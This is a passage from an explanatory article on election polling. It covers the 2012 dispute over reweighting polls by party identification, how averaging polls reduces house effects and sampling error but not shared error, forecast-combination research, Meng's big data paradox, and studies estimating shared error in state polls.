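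Blumenthal's explanation was that party identification is an attitude. Pollsters ask people which party they consider themselves part of, and some people's answers change with the news. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation and Election Polls in 2012* (2012) provides direct evidence of this. Pew interviewed the same voters in October 2008 and again in November, and 15% changed their answer within a month. Of those who called themselves Republicans in October, 17% no longer did in November.

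People often change the party they identify with for the same reasons that they change their vote. If a candidate gains support, more people will probably identify with that candidate's party, and a pollster who holds the party shares fixed will miss some of the gain. Pew called fixing the shares "tantamount to saying we know how well each candidate is doing" before the survey has begun. There was also no official source for the right shares. Exit polls ask about party, but the latest one was nearly two years old, and it covered voters, while most pollsters start with a sample of all adults.

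Gallup had addressed this problem some years earlier in a statement by Frank Newport. Suppose a new poll has fewer Democrats than the last one. The poll may have reached too few Democrats, in which case weighting on party would help. But some people may have changed their minds, or the questionnaire may have affected their answers. In either case the sample is sound, and weighting would distort it. Gallup usually asked about party near the end, so a survey full of questions about terrorism, for example, might lead a few more people to call themselves Republicans than one about domestic policy. If 5% of respondents move from Democrat to independent and another 5% from independent to Republican, the gap between the parties moves by 10 points, even though 90% gave the same answer as before.

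Gallup thought real change and question effects were at least as likely to be the cause as a bad sample. It had good evidence that both happen, including an Associated Press/Ipsos experiment in which asking about party at the start of the survey often gave different party shares from asking at the end. But this evidence could not show how often a bad sample was the cause.

Chambers also applied one firm's party shares to other firms' polls. Scott Rasmussen, who founded Rasmussen Reports, objected to this himself. "You cannot compare partisan weighting from one polling firm to another," he told BuzzFeed, because some firms ask how people are registered, some ask what they consider themselves, and some press independents to say which party they lean towards. The choice of question can greatly change the party shares. In a Florida poll that Blumenthal cites, 36% of voters considered themselves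 independents or supporters of a minor party, but only 18% had registered outside the two main parties.

This also weakens McLaughlin's argument about independents, because people move in and out of that group. In the invented poll, suppose that 3% of the sample are Romney voters who used to call themselves Republicans and now call themselves independents. Before they switched, the poll had 32% Republicans and 32% independents, and Obama led among independents by 47% to 44%. Afterwards, it had 29% Republicans and 35% independents, and Romney led among independents by 49% to 43%. Obama's overall lead was 4.1 points both times, because nobody had changed their vote. But McLaughlin would have seen a candidate losing independents and relying on a suspicious shortage of Republicans. Reweighting makes this worse, because it raises the share of Republicans while still counting the former Republicans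 as independents.

### What happened on election day

Obama won by 3.9 points. The exit poll had 38% Democrats and 32% Republicans. The invented poll shows how much each of the competing party splits would have mattered:

| Source of the party shares | Democrats minus Republicans | Lead in the invented poll |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | −4.3 | Romney +5.5 |
| Gallup's likely voters | −1.0 | Romney +2.6 |
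| Chambers's web poll | +0.4 | Romney +1.4 |
| Exit poll | +6.0 | Obama +3.5 |

The leads depend on invented answers, so only the differences between the rows matter. Replacing the exit poll's shares with Rasmussen's moves the result by 9 points. An exit poll is also a survey and can be wrong, but this one had more than 20,000 respondents and was weighted to the actual vote, so a 10-point error in its party balance is very unlikely.

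McLaughlin was right that Obama would lose independents. If partisans were as loyal as in the example, the exit poll's party shares and Obama's 3.9-point win imply that Romney won independents by about 5 points. But McLaughlin was wrong to treat the 2008 electorate as an anomaly. Best and Krueger show that Democrats' 38% share in 2012 was about their average over several decades, and that Republicans' 32% was the same as in 2008. The unusual year was 2004, when Republicans reached 37%.

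Gallup's error came mainly from misjudging who would vote. It expected 78% of voters to be non-Hispanic whites, but the exit poll found 72%. About 80% of other voters chose Obama, compared with 39% of whites, so this mistake alone would have lowered his margin by about 5 points. Gallup also expected people under 30 to make up 13% of voters. They made up 19%, and had been at least 17% in every presidential election since 1984. A critic could have found both faults before the election by comparing Gallup's expected electorate with earlier ones, and correcting them would have moved the poll towards Obama.

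The other polls were wrong too, but in the opposite direction from the one Chambers had claimed. The AAPOR (2025) review of the 2024 polls, which also covered earlier elections, found that national polls in the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign overstated Romney's position by 3.0 points on average, and state polls by 1.9. McLaughlin was right to worry that the polls might share an error, but he guessed its direction wrong, even though his evidence looked sensible.

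Soon after the election, Kwak, a blogger on economics, noticed that Obama had beaten Silver's final forecast in seven of the nine main swing states, by an average of 1.1 points across all nine. In Iowa, Silver had him ahead by 3.2 points and he won by 5.7. In the other states and the District of Columbia, the average difference was only 0.4 points. Kwak suggested that Obama's campaign had been unusually good at getting supporters to vote in the swing states, and that political reporters could have discovered this in advance if they had looked. That is possible, but the differences were small enough to have other explanations, and Kwak's evidence for the turnout operation came after the election.

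Chambers conceded quickly. "Nate Silver was right, and I was wrong," he said in an interview quoted by Daily Kos. He blamed his assumptions about the party balance.

### What the doubters had partly right

The critics of 2012 reasonably asked whether a rise in the number of Democrats in the polls meant there were more Democrats or just that Democrats were answering more often. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that such rises in the autumn of 2012 were largely due to Democrats answering more often.

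Most people thought Obama lost his first debate with Romney, on October 3. He led Romney by 51% to 42% in Pew's mid-September poll, but the two were tied at 46% in its poll just after the debate. The people in the two polls also gave different accounts of how they had voted in 2008. In September, 47% said they had voted for Obama and 32% for his opponent, John McCain. In October, 42% said Obama and 37% said McCain. Between the two polls, Obama's lead over Romney fell by 9 points, and his lead over McCain in remembered votes fell by 10.

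People's 2008 votes were fixed, so a change in the votes they reported meant that either their memories had shifted along with their opinions or different people were answering. Two separate samples can't show which, because nobody knows what the October respondents would have said in September. The researchers therefore interviewed the same people repeatedly through the Xbox, a games console whose users could answer a short survey every day. The analysis used 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the debate and who completed 336,805 interviews in all. They had given their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first took part.

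The panel was 93% male, and two thirds of its members were under 30. Gelman and colleagues corrected for this with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which divides voters into thousands of narrow groups, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California. A statistical model estimates how each group would vote, using data from similar groups when a group has few respondents. The analyst then weights each estimate by the group's share of the electorate and adds up the results. Gelman and colleagues took these shares from the 2008 exit poll.

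When the researchers adjusted only for demographics and state, the panel's results matched the ordinary polls. Obama's share of the two-party vote fell by 6 points in the four days after the debate, a 12-point change in the lead. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, his share fell by only 2 to 3 points, a change of 4 to 6 points in the lead, and he stayed ahead throughout the campaign. For a couple of weeks, Democrats had been less willing to take the survey. Only 0.5% of the panel switched from Obama to Romney around the debate, and 0.2% switched from Romney to Obama.

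Pew's 2012 objection to weighting on party did not apply here, because the researchers used the party affiliation each person gave at the start. Someone who stopped calling himself a Democrat after the debate still counted as one, so a real loss of support among Democrats would have shown up in the result.

Games console users are not typical of the electorate, but a very different panel supports the finding. RAND, a research institute, questioned the same 3,666 people every week and paid them for each interview, and about 80% responded. With so little change in who answered, Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51% after the debate, while in Pew's polls it fell from 55% to 48%. Gelman and colleagues did not analyze turnout. If people who stop answering polls also become less likely to vote, a poll that loses them might still predict the election well. The researchers thought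 this unlikely in 2012, because the missing Democrats had returned by the third debate.

This gives some support to the people who complained in September that the polls had too many Democrats. Obama had beaten McCain by 7 points in 2008, but the votes that Pew's September respondents remembered casting gave him a lead of 15. Some of the difference may come from people falsely remembering a vote for the winner, but in October the remembered lead was only 5. Pew's July poll, which had Obama ahead by 10, probably also had too many Democrats. Among registered voters, it had 13 points more Democrats than Republicans, when Pew's average was about 7. Resetting that gap to 7 would cut Obama's lead to about 5 points, if partisans were as loyal as in the invented poll. The true lead in July is unknown, but 5 is closer to the final result. Resetting the party shares to Rasmussen's would have put Romney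 well ahead.

In October the same problem worked against Obama. Correcting for it consistently would have meant adding Democrats to the polls after the debate, but the unskewers were still adding Republicans.

### How party weighting differs from unskewing

Pollsters have since adopted much of what Pew and Gallup argued against. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024) compared national polls from the 2016 and 2024 campaigns and found more weighting on education and past vote, with some firms adding party. By 2024, most national polls weighted on party, past vote or both.

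Pew itself now weights on party. Kennedy (2026), in *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations*, accepts that there are good arguments against the practice and says that Pew made many of them itself. Pew says that far fewer people now respond to surveys and that one party's supporters have become more likely to respond than the other's. In Gallup's terms, a bad sample is now a more likely explanation for an odd party balance than it used to be. In a note added to its 2012 article, Pew says the same and points out that its current weighting differs from the kind the article rejected.

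One difference is the source of the target. Chambers used an automated telephone poll whose party question differed from those in the polls he was correcting. Many pollsters now use Pew's annual benchmark survey. *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (SSRS, 2026) describes how SSRS selects people for it from the Postal Service's list of addresses. About 30% respond, according to Morris, many times the rate for an ordinary poll, and Pew Research Center notes that the survey gets a higher share of Republicans even before weighting. Pollsters who plan to use this target can ask about party in the same words. For past vote, the target is the official result.

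The target is also fixed earlier. The result of the last election was known years before the poll, and a panel can record each member's party before the campaign begins, as the Xbox study did. Chambers chose his target after seeing a poll he disliked, and changed it six weeks before the election. Pollsters can still choose between benchmarks, and their choice can move a lead by several points, as the experiments with party targets showed. But a pollster who settles the target before the interviews start can't choose it for the lead it produces.

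Finally, pollsters can test the procedure. Strength In Numbers' *All polls are models now* (2026) describes polls as samples run through models that, in backtesting, roughly match the population on several benchmarks. Backtesting means applying a method to old data and checking the result against something already known, as Morris did with party targets on the 2020 and 2024 elections. Chambers started in July 2012, and the first election on which he could test his target was the one he was trying to predict. He could have learned from the argument over the 2004 polls, since the Democrats who wanted to reset those samples would have made them worse.

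Giving every Republican a weight of 1.30 also increases the share of older and white respondents, because Republicans are more likely to be older and white. A pollster with the individual interviews can adjust the other weights until party, age and race all match their targets. Chambers couldn't do this because he had only the published tables.

None of this fully answers the objection that party identification moves with opinion, since an annual benchmark can be months old. People disagreed in 2012 about what a high share of Democrats in a poll meant, and it is still ambiguous. Josh Clinton's 2024 survey had more Democrats than some other polls, and he wrote in Good Authority (2024) that this could mean Democrats were more eager to vote, or only more willing to take the survey.

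### Does it make polls more accurate?

In the AAPOR review, polls that weighted on party identification were slightly more accurate in 2024, though this may be due to the firms that do it rather than the weighting itself. Polls that weighted on official party registration sometimes had larger errors.

The task force's reweighting of the firms' raw interviews is better evidence because it changes only the weights. Adding the 2020 vote to demographic weights reduced the polls' bias, measured as their average overstatement of the Democrats, but not their variance. The standard deviation of the results was 4.0 points before and 4.1 after. Some polls had not recorded the 2020 vote, so the comparison is between slightly different sets of polls, and the exact size of the reduction in bias is uncertain.

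The task force also found that, across 50 surveys, people's behaviour in 2020 accounted for between 50% and more than 80% of the difference between the raw data and the 2024 results. Pollsters could not have corrected all of that difference by using past vote during the campaign, because they did not know which 2020 voters would stay at home or how many new voters would turn out. Some firms were about as accurate without using past vote. The task force concluded that judicious use of past vote can improve accuracy but carries risk.

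Even with so many firms weighting on politics, national polls in 2024 still overstated Harris's position by 2.5 points on average.

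## What does averaging remove, and what does it leave?

An average of the 2024 national polls would have been wrong by the same 2.5 points. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between polls or between firms, so it helps less when more of a typical poll's error is shared.

### The error in one poll and in twenty

We can write the lead in any poll as a sum:

poll's lead = true lead + shared error + house effect + sampling error

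The shared error is the same in every poll of an election. It might arise because one party's supporters are harder for any firm to reach. The house effect is the same in every poll by one firm but differs between firms, and the sampling error differs from poll to poll. Psychologists describe human judgment similarly. Yaniv (2011), for example, treats a person's estimate as the truth plus a random error and a constant bias.

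Nobody knows these errors before the election, so we treat them as random, with a long-run average of zero, and describe their usual size by their standard deviations: s for the shared error, h for house effects and e for sampling error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the variance of one poll's error is s² + h² + e².

Now average n polls from k firms, with the same number from each firm. The shared error stays as it was, because the average of n identical numbers is that number. The house effects become the average of k independent quantities. Adding them up gives a variance of kh², and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves h²/k. The same steps reduce the sampling variance to e²/n. Therefore:

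variance of the average's error = s² + h²/k + e²/n

Suppose e is 3.2 points, which is about right for 1,000 random interviews. The values for h and s, 2 points and 3 points, are invented. The typical error in the table is the square root of the total variance.

| Polls | Firms | Shared variance | House variance | Sampling variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 10.24 | 4.82 |
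| 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2.05 | 3.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.8 | 2.05 | 3.44 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.51 | 3.68 |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 3.15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.01 |

Averaging 20 polls from 10 firms cuts the typical error by about a third, from 4.8 points to 3.15. Another 980 polls would remove only 0.14 points more, and no number of polls gets the error below 3 points. An average of five polls from five firms is also more accurate than an average of 20 from one firm.

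If some firms publish more polls than others, the house variance is h² times the sum of the squares of each firm's share of the polls. Suppose one firm conducts 11 of the 20 polls and nine others conduct one each. The house variance is then 4 × (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²), or 1.3, about the same as if three firms had each conducted a third of the polls.

The scatter of the polls reflects house effects and sampling errors but not the shared error. In the example with 20 polls from 10 firms, an analyst who relied on the scatter would estimate the average's typical error at √(0.4 + 0.51), or just under 1 point, and its margin of error at about 1.9 points, when the real margin, including the shared error, is 6.2 points.

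A Simply Statistics post relied on the scatter in this way after the 2012 election, arguing that individual polls may be a bit biased but the biases average out to zero, so with many polls one can estimate the standard error directly from the data. That is reasonable for house effects. A shared error may average out over many elections, but that doesn't help someone reading the polls for a single election. Even in 2012, when forecasters who averaged polls did very well, national polls overstated Romney's position by 3 points on average.

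An average of polls is more reliable for changes in opinion than for its level. If the same 10 firms each conduct two polls in September and two in October, subtracting one month's average from the other removes their house effects and the error they share. Only sampling error remains, so the measured change has a typical error of about 1 point, compared with 4.5 points for the change between two polls of 1,000 people by one firm. This works only if the shared error stays the same, and it didn't after the first debate in 2012, when Democrats became less willing to answer polls for a couple of weeks.

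### Better than the typical poll, but not always the best

The formula depends on assumptions about how errors arise. Whether or not those assumptions hold, the average of several polls is never further from the true result than the polls are on average.

To prove this, call the polls' errors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, positive if the poll is too favourable to the Democrat and negative if it is too favourable to the Republican. The average's error is |x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ|/n, and the polls' mean error is (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)/n. Errors in opposite directions at least partly cancel in the first sum but not in the second, which ignores their signs. The average's error therefore can't be larger than the polls' mean error, and the two are equal only if no two errors point in opposite directions.

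Larrick and Soll, who study decision-making, say that estimates "bracket" the truth when they fall on both sides of it. In experiments reported in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, they found that people commonly think the average of two judges' estimates will be no more accurate than the average judge. That is true only if the estimates never bracket the truth.

Both cases occur in the earlier example of two pollsters, where the true lead was 4 points. The first pollster's polls showed leads of 1, 7, 3, 6 and 3. Their mean error was 2 points, but their average was exactly right. The second pollster's polls showed leads of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 7. Their mean error was 3 points, and their average was also off by 3. A reader who picked the poll with a lead of 6 would have beaten that average, because that poll was off by only 2.

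*Combining Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013) gives a real example from 2012, using statistical models that predicted the election months in advance. Obama won by 4.0 points among votes for the two main candidates. Alan Abramowitz's model had predicted 1.2 and Carl Klarner's 2.4. Their average, 1.8, missed by 2.2 points, while Klarner's model alone missed by 1.6. But Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien's model had predicted 5.2, and averaging that with Abramowitz's prediction gives 3.2, which misses by 0.8 and is closer than either.

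The average of two forecasts is more accurate than the better one if one forecast is too high, the other is too low, and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If one forecast is a points too high and the other is b points too low, with b larger, the average is (b − a)/2 points too low. That error is smaller than a whenever b is less than 3a.

We can't simply use the best forecast instead of averaging, because we don't know which one it is until the votes are counted, and a good record is a weak guide to which will be best next time. Graefe and colleagues cite a comparison of nine election models from 1996 to 2004 in which none was always the most accurate. They also describe an experiment in which most people with two sources of advice tried to work out which was better instead of combining them, and this made them less accurate.

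Even a reader who was good at judging polls would find a large average hard to beat. Suppose she could identify a firm with no house effect. In the invented example, one of its polls would have a typical error of 4.4 points, compared with 3.15 for the average of 20 polls. If the poll also had no shared error, leaving only sampling error, its typical error would be 3.2 points. A perfectly conducted poll of 1,000 people would be about as accurate as the average of 20 ordinary ones. The average of two perfect polls would be much more accurate, with a typical error of about 2.3 points.

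### What researchers have learned from combining forecasts

People combined estimates long before opinion polls existed. In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was very close to its true weight. *The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, is usually treated as the start of modern research on combining forecasts. It combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set.

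Bates and Granger worked out which weights give a combined forecast the smallest error. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c (a measure of how much their errors move together), the best weight on the first is (v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c), and the rest goes on the second.

In the invented example, two polls from different firms have 1,000 and 4,000 interviews. Their variances are 23.24 and 15.56, and their covariance is the shared variance, 9. The formula gives the smaller poll a weight of 0.32 and the larger one 0.68. The larger poll gets only about twice the weight for four times the interviews, because a bigger sample doesn't reduce a house effect. The typical error is 3.67 points with these weights and 3.77 with equal weights, a gain of only a tenth of a point.

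The shared variance affects v₁, v₂ and c equally, so it cancels out of the formula. The shared error remains however an analyst weights the polls.

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed two decades of this research and compiled a bibliography of more than 200 works. He called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy. In many studies, the simple average had performed best or almost best, even though statisticians had developed weights meant to improve on it. Clemen listed this result as a question for future research, and it later became known as the forecast combination puzzle.

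Much of the explanation is that analysts have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and those estimates are wrong too. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis showed that if the ideal weights are nearly equal, the error from estimating them can outweigh the benefit of using them. This problem is serious for polls because pollsters' records are short. If a firm has polled six elections, an estimate of its error variance will typically be off by almost 60%. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before one produces a meaningfully better forecast.

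The finding has held up in large comparisons. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations* that a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly data in the recent M4 forecasting competition. But Graefe and colleagues think estimated weights may work better than equal ones when there are only a few forecasts, their accuracy differs widely and there is plenty of past data. They also advise forecasters to fix the procedure before looking at the data, unlike the unskewers of 2012, because forecasters who don't may adjust it to get the answer they want, perhaps without noticing.

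Graefe and colleagues test these ideas on elections through PollyVote, which began in 2004. It combines polls, statistical models, experts' predictions and prices from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on the result. PollyVote averages the forecasts within each type, then gives each type equal weight in the final average, so that 20 similar models don't outweigh one betting market. Over the last 100 days of the six presidential campaigns from 1992 to 2012, its error was 59% lower than that of a typical individual poll and 16% lower than the market's. The researchers calculated the forecasts for the first three of those elections afterwards.

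The 59% reduction in error comes from more than averaging polls. PollyVote also uses other kinds of evidence, and it adjusts the poll average based on how polls at the same stage of earlier campaigns compared with the result, which usually shrinks a large early lead. Averaging and adjusting the polls together reduced their error by 39%. In 2008 the two steps increased the error by 40%, because the financial crisis widened Obama's lead when past campaigns suggested that it would shrink.

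Combining works best when the forecasts come from different methods and data. In a study of 22 economic forecasters cited by Graefe and colleagues, averaging pairs with the most similar methods reduced the error by 2%, while averaging the least similar pairs reduced it by 21%. Similar methods tend to produce similar errors, which count as shared error in the formula. Polls differ less from one another than they do from an economic model or a betting market, so averaging them cancels less error. Adding other methods helps only if their errors differ too. In 2016 PollyVote's combined forecast put Hillary Clinton 5 points ahead in the two-party vote, but she won it by about 2 points and lost the election.

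### The comparison with meta-analysis

Medical researchers combine clinical trials of the same treatment using meta-analysis, which relies on much the same mathematics as a polling average. A common form assumes that each trial's result differs from the overall effect because of both chance and real differences between trials, such as the patients' ages or the dose. These real differences correspond to house effects in polling. They limit how much weight a large trial gets, just as house effects limited the poll with 4,000 interviews to only about twice the weight of the one with 1,000.

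Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon (2019) apply this approach to the 2015 Spanish election in *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition*. They average published polls after correcting for house effects, for differences in the quality of pollsters' methods, and for the time left before the vote. They then combine the result with a model, built from official surveys and census data, that estimates how the national vote will translate into seats in each province.

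However, a clinical trial has a protection that polls lack, because it randomly assigns patients to a treatment or control group and compares the two. If the people who volunteer are healthier than other patients, both groups are healthier, and much of the bias disappears in the comparison. An election poll has no control group, so if its respondents don't represent the voters, the whole error affects the estimated lead. The closest equivalent in polling is the change between two polls by the same firm, where a constant bias also cancels.

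Meta-analysts usually check how each trial assigned its patients and may leave out the badly run ones, so their example supports combining polls but gives no reason to stop examining each poll's methods. They also worry about missing studies, because researchers are less likely to publish dull results. Pollsters can likewise withhold a result that looks odd, which makes the published polls agree more closely than they should.

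An election eventually reveals the right answer, so analysts can measure the polls' shared error in past elections and allow for one of similar size in the next. Meta-analysts rarely get such a check. But allowing for the error in polls requires a record of past errors, which new parties don't have. Two new parties, Podemos and Ciudadanos, won 31% of the seats in Spain in 2015 after having none in the previous parliament, and there was no record of how far polls had missed their support in earlier general elections.

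### How 2.3 million interviews can be worth 400

Adding up the samples makes a polling average look extremely precise. Meng (2018), a Harvard statistician, roughly estimates in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that the polls of the 2016 presidential election together interviewed up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.13 points on the lead. But Meng shows that a very small bias in who responds could make all those interviews no more informative than a random sample of about 400 people.

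Suppose that Trump is tied with his opponents, and that 0.95% of his supporters answer a poll compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, but 47.5% of the respondents will support Trump and 52.5% won't, so he will appear to trail by 5 points. That 5-point error appears in the combined sample of 2.3 million people and, on average, in each poll of 1,000 within it.

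Meng's formula for the error in a candidate's share of the sample is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of what the poll measures, about 0.5 for support for a candidate in a close race. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between supporting the candidate and being in the sample. In the example it is −0.005, so the error is −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5, or −2.5 percentage points on Trump's share. A random sample of 400 has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points.

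A correlation of 0.005 would be negligible in most research, but it is far larger than the correlation of around 0.00007 that random selection from 230 million people would typically produce. Keeping the correlation that low is why a small random sample can be so accurate. There is no such limit on the correlation when people decide for themselves whether to respond.

Meng got the figure of −0.005 by comparing the 2016 Cooperative Election Study with the election results. Chooi did the same for 2024 and found a correlation of −0.003 for Trump voters after allowing for turnout. Without that allowance, the study's state samples estimated Trump's share only as accurately as random samples of 12 to 22 people would. The largest sample, 4,222 people in Texas, was equivalent to 19 random respondents, while the smallest, 85 people in Vermont, was equivalent to 12.

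These figures come from raw data, so the problem is smaller in published polls, where weighting removes some of the bias. The invented example, with its shared error of 3 points, is a better guide to how accurate a polling average might be. In a close race, a random sample of n people has a standard error on the lead of 1/√n, so we can calculate how many random respondents would give the same typical error.

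| Source | Interviews | Typical error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poll | 1,000 | 4.82 | 430 |
| 20 polls from 10 firms | 20,000 | 3.15 | 1,010 |
| Unlimited polls and firms | Unlimited | 3.00 | 1,110 |

The average is worth more than twice as much as a single poll, but far less than its 20,000 interviews suggest. The danger is that analysts will calculate its margin of error from all 20,000 interviews. Suppose every poll leans 3 points in the same direction and there are no house effects. The wide margin of error from one poll of 1,000 people would still include the true lead about 85% of the time. The margin from 20 such polls combined would include it about 1% of the time. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Mark the Ballot, a blog about combining polls, points out that an aggregator who ignores correlated errors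 can mislead people more than the individual polls do.

The same thing happens outside elections. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. Both overestimated how many adults had received a first dose, but the survey with a median sample of 25,000 was less accurate than the one with 2,700.

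Nobody can calculate the ρ in Meng's formula from the sample alone, because the sample contains no information about the people who didn't respond. The formula assumes that people answer truthfully. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the formula therefore leaves out other kinds of survey error, and that a high correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

Meng concludes that small, high-quality sources should get far more weight than their size alone would justify. Suppose one poll of 1,000 people has only sampling error, and an analyst adds it to the 20 ordinary polls. If all 21 count equally, the typical error falls from 3.15 points to 3.0. If the new poll gets half the weight, it falls to about 2.2. Equal weights are hard to beat when polls have similar faults, but they would waste most of the information in a poll without those faults.

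The analyst would have to recognize such a poll before the election, and a careful design isn't enough to identify one. The American National Election Study had a random sample and a high response rate, but it overstated Biden's lead by 6.7 points in 2020.

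## How wrong is a single poll, and how much of the error do polls share?

The 3-point shared error in those examples is an assumption. Researchers estimate actual polling errors by comparing polls with election results. Several firms usually poll the same race, so researchers can also estimate how much of the error the polls shared.

A poll's absolute error is the distance between the lead it showed and the actual lead. The signed error also records the direction, and is positive here if the poll was too favourable to the Democrat. Suppose a set of polls has an average absolute error of 3 points. If their average signed error is close to zero, they missed in both directions, and averaging them would have removed nearly all of the error. If the average signed error is also 3, every poll missed in the same direction, and averaging would have removed nothing.

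### Opinion can change after the poll

Comparing a poll with the election result counts any change in opinion after the poll as polling error. A poll that had a candidate ahead by 4 points in mid-October could have been exactly right even if she lost in November. Researchers usually deal with this by using only late polls.

Even late polls could miss a last-minute change in how people vote. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues examined 7,040 state polls from the last 100 days of campaigns between 2004 and 2012. Early polls missed by more, but polls taken a month before the election missed by about as much as polls taken a week before. They concluded that voters changing their minds explains little of the error in late polls. Their comparison doesn't rule out a swing in the last few days, which would make both groups of polls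 equally wrong. In 2024, at least, there is little sign of such a swing. AAPOR found that national polls completed in the last three days overstated Harris's position by 2.5 points, the same as polls from the last two weeks.

### What 4,221 polls show

For their main analysis, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They reported errors in the Republican's share of the two-party vote, which have to be doubled to get errors on the lead. The typical error on the lead was about 7 points, about twice the 3.5 points implied by the published margin for a poll of 800 people.

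| Race | Polls | Typical error | Expected from random sampling | Polls whose margin of error included the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, by state | 1,496 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 88% |
| Senate | 1,646 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 73% |
| Governor | 1,079 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 74% |

The last column would be about 95% if polls had only sampling error. Over the whole period the errors favoured neither party.

Errors this large could mean that polls of a race scatter widely around the right answer, or that they all lean the same way. Averages help distinguish the two. Each race had about seven polls. If their errors were independent, the average would typically miss by well under half as much as a single poll, but the real averages missed by much more than that. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual sampling variance. The averages of those polls still came much closer to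 the election results than the real averages did, so extra scatter alone can't explain the misses.

They then estimated the two parts with a statistical model. It treats each poll's result as a draw from a normal distribution with mean p and variance σ², where

logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt

σ² = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

Here v is the actual result, n is the number of respondents and t is the time between the poll and the election. The model uses the logit of p, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to keep p between 0 and 1. α is the error that all polls of the race would share on election day, and β allows that error to grow or shrink steadily over the last three weeks. τ² is any variance beyond what random sampling produces, such as variance from weighting. It also includes house effects, because the model doesn't estimate them separately.

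Each race has its own α, β and τ, but the model assumes that races resemble one another. If a race has only two polls, its estimates stay close to those for a typical race. As a check, the researchers ran the model on simulated random samples, where the shared error should be zero, and it estimated an average of about 0.4 points on the lead. For real polls the estimates were many times larger:

| Race | Average size of the shared error | Standard deviation of polls around it | Shared part of the squared error |
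|---|---|---|---|
| President, by state | 2.4 | 4.4 | about 30% |
| Senate | 4.2 | 5.6 | about 45% |
| Governor | 4.6 | 5.4 | about 55% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that shared errors follow a bell curve. Shared errors with an average size of 2.4 points would then have a standard deviation of 3.0, so the 3 points in the invented example is about right for presidential races. For Senate races the standard deviation is 5.3 points, so averaging any number of polls would reduce the typical error only from 7.7 points to 5.3.

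Polls of different races in the same state also share error. When polls of a state's presidential race overestimated one party's margin, polls of its Senate race usually did the same, with a correlation of 0.50. This makes sense if the same people fail to answer both sets of polls, or if an unexpectedly high turnout by one party's supporters affects both races. A forecaster who treats the two averages as independent evidence will be too confident about both.

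The ratio of a poll's total error to the error its margin implies grows with the sample size, so "twice the margin of error", a popular summary of these findings, isn't a general rule. A reader of *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post about the paper, objected that bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and one of the paper's authors agreed. In the estimates for Senate races, the ratio is about 1.7 with 400 interviews, 2.3 with 1,000 and 4.3 with 4,000, because a bigger sample reduces the margin much more than the total error.

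### Undecided voters and changing opinions

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues left out undecided respondents, in effect assuming that they would split like everyone else. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, dropped that assumption. They used 1,905 state polls from the last 35 days of the 2004 to 2016 presidential campaigns, and added terms for undecided voters and for the house effects of 39 firms.

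In the last week of the 2016 campaign, 5.1% of voters in national polls were undecided. In the three previous elections, the share was between 2.7% and 3.9%. The average shared error in state polls, estimated for election day, was 4.8 points on the lead in 2016 and between 1.6 and 2.6 points in the earlier years. Without the part attributed to undecided voters in the model, the 2016 figure falls to 2.2 points, so undecided voters seem to explain most of the increase.

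The estimate is probably too high, though. The model attributes an average of 2.1 points of vote share in 2016 to undecided voters, who made up an estimated 5.5% of the electorate. In an evenly divided state, about 88% of them would have had to choose the same candidate to move his share that far. Some probably did break heavily for Trump. But polls may also have missed more of his supporters in states where more people were undecided, and the model can't easily separate the two explanations.

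Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, questioned how earlier work had handled changes in opinion. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' model allowed only for a steady drift, so if opinion jumped after a debate and then settled, the jump would count as polling error.

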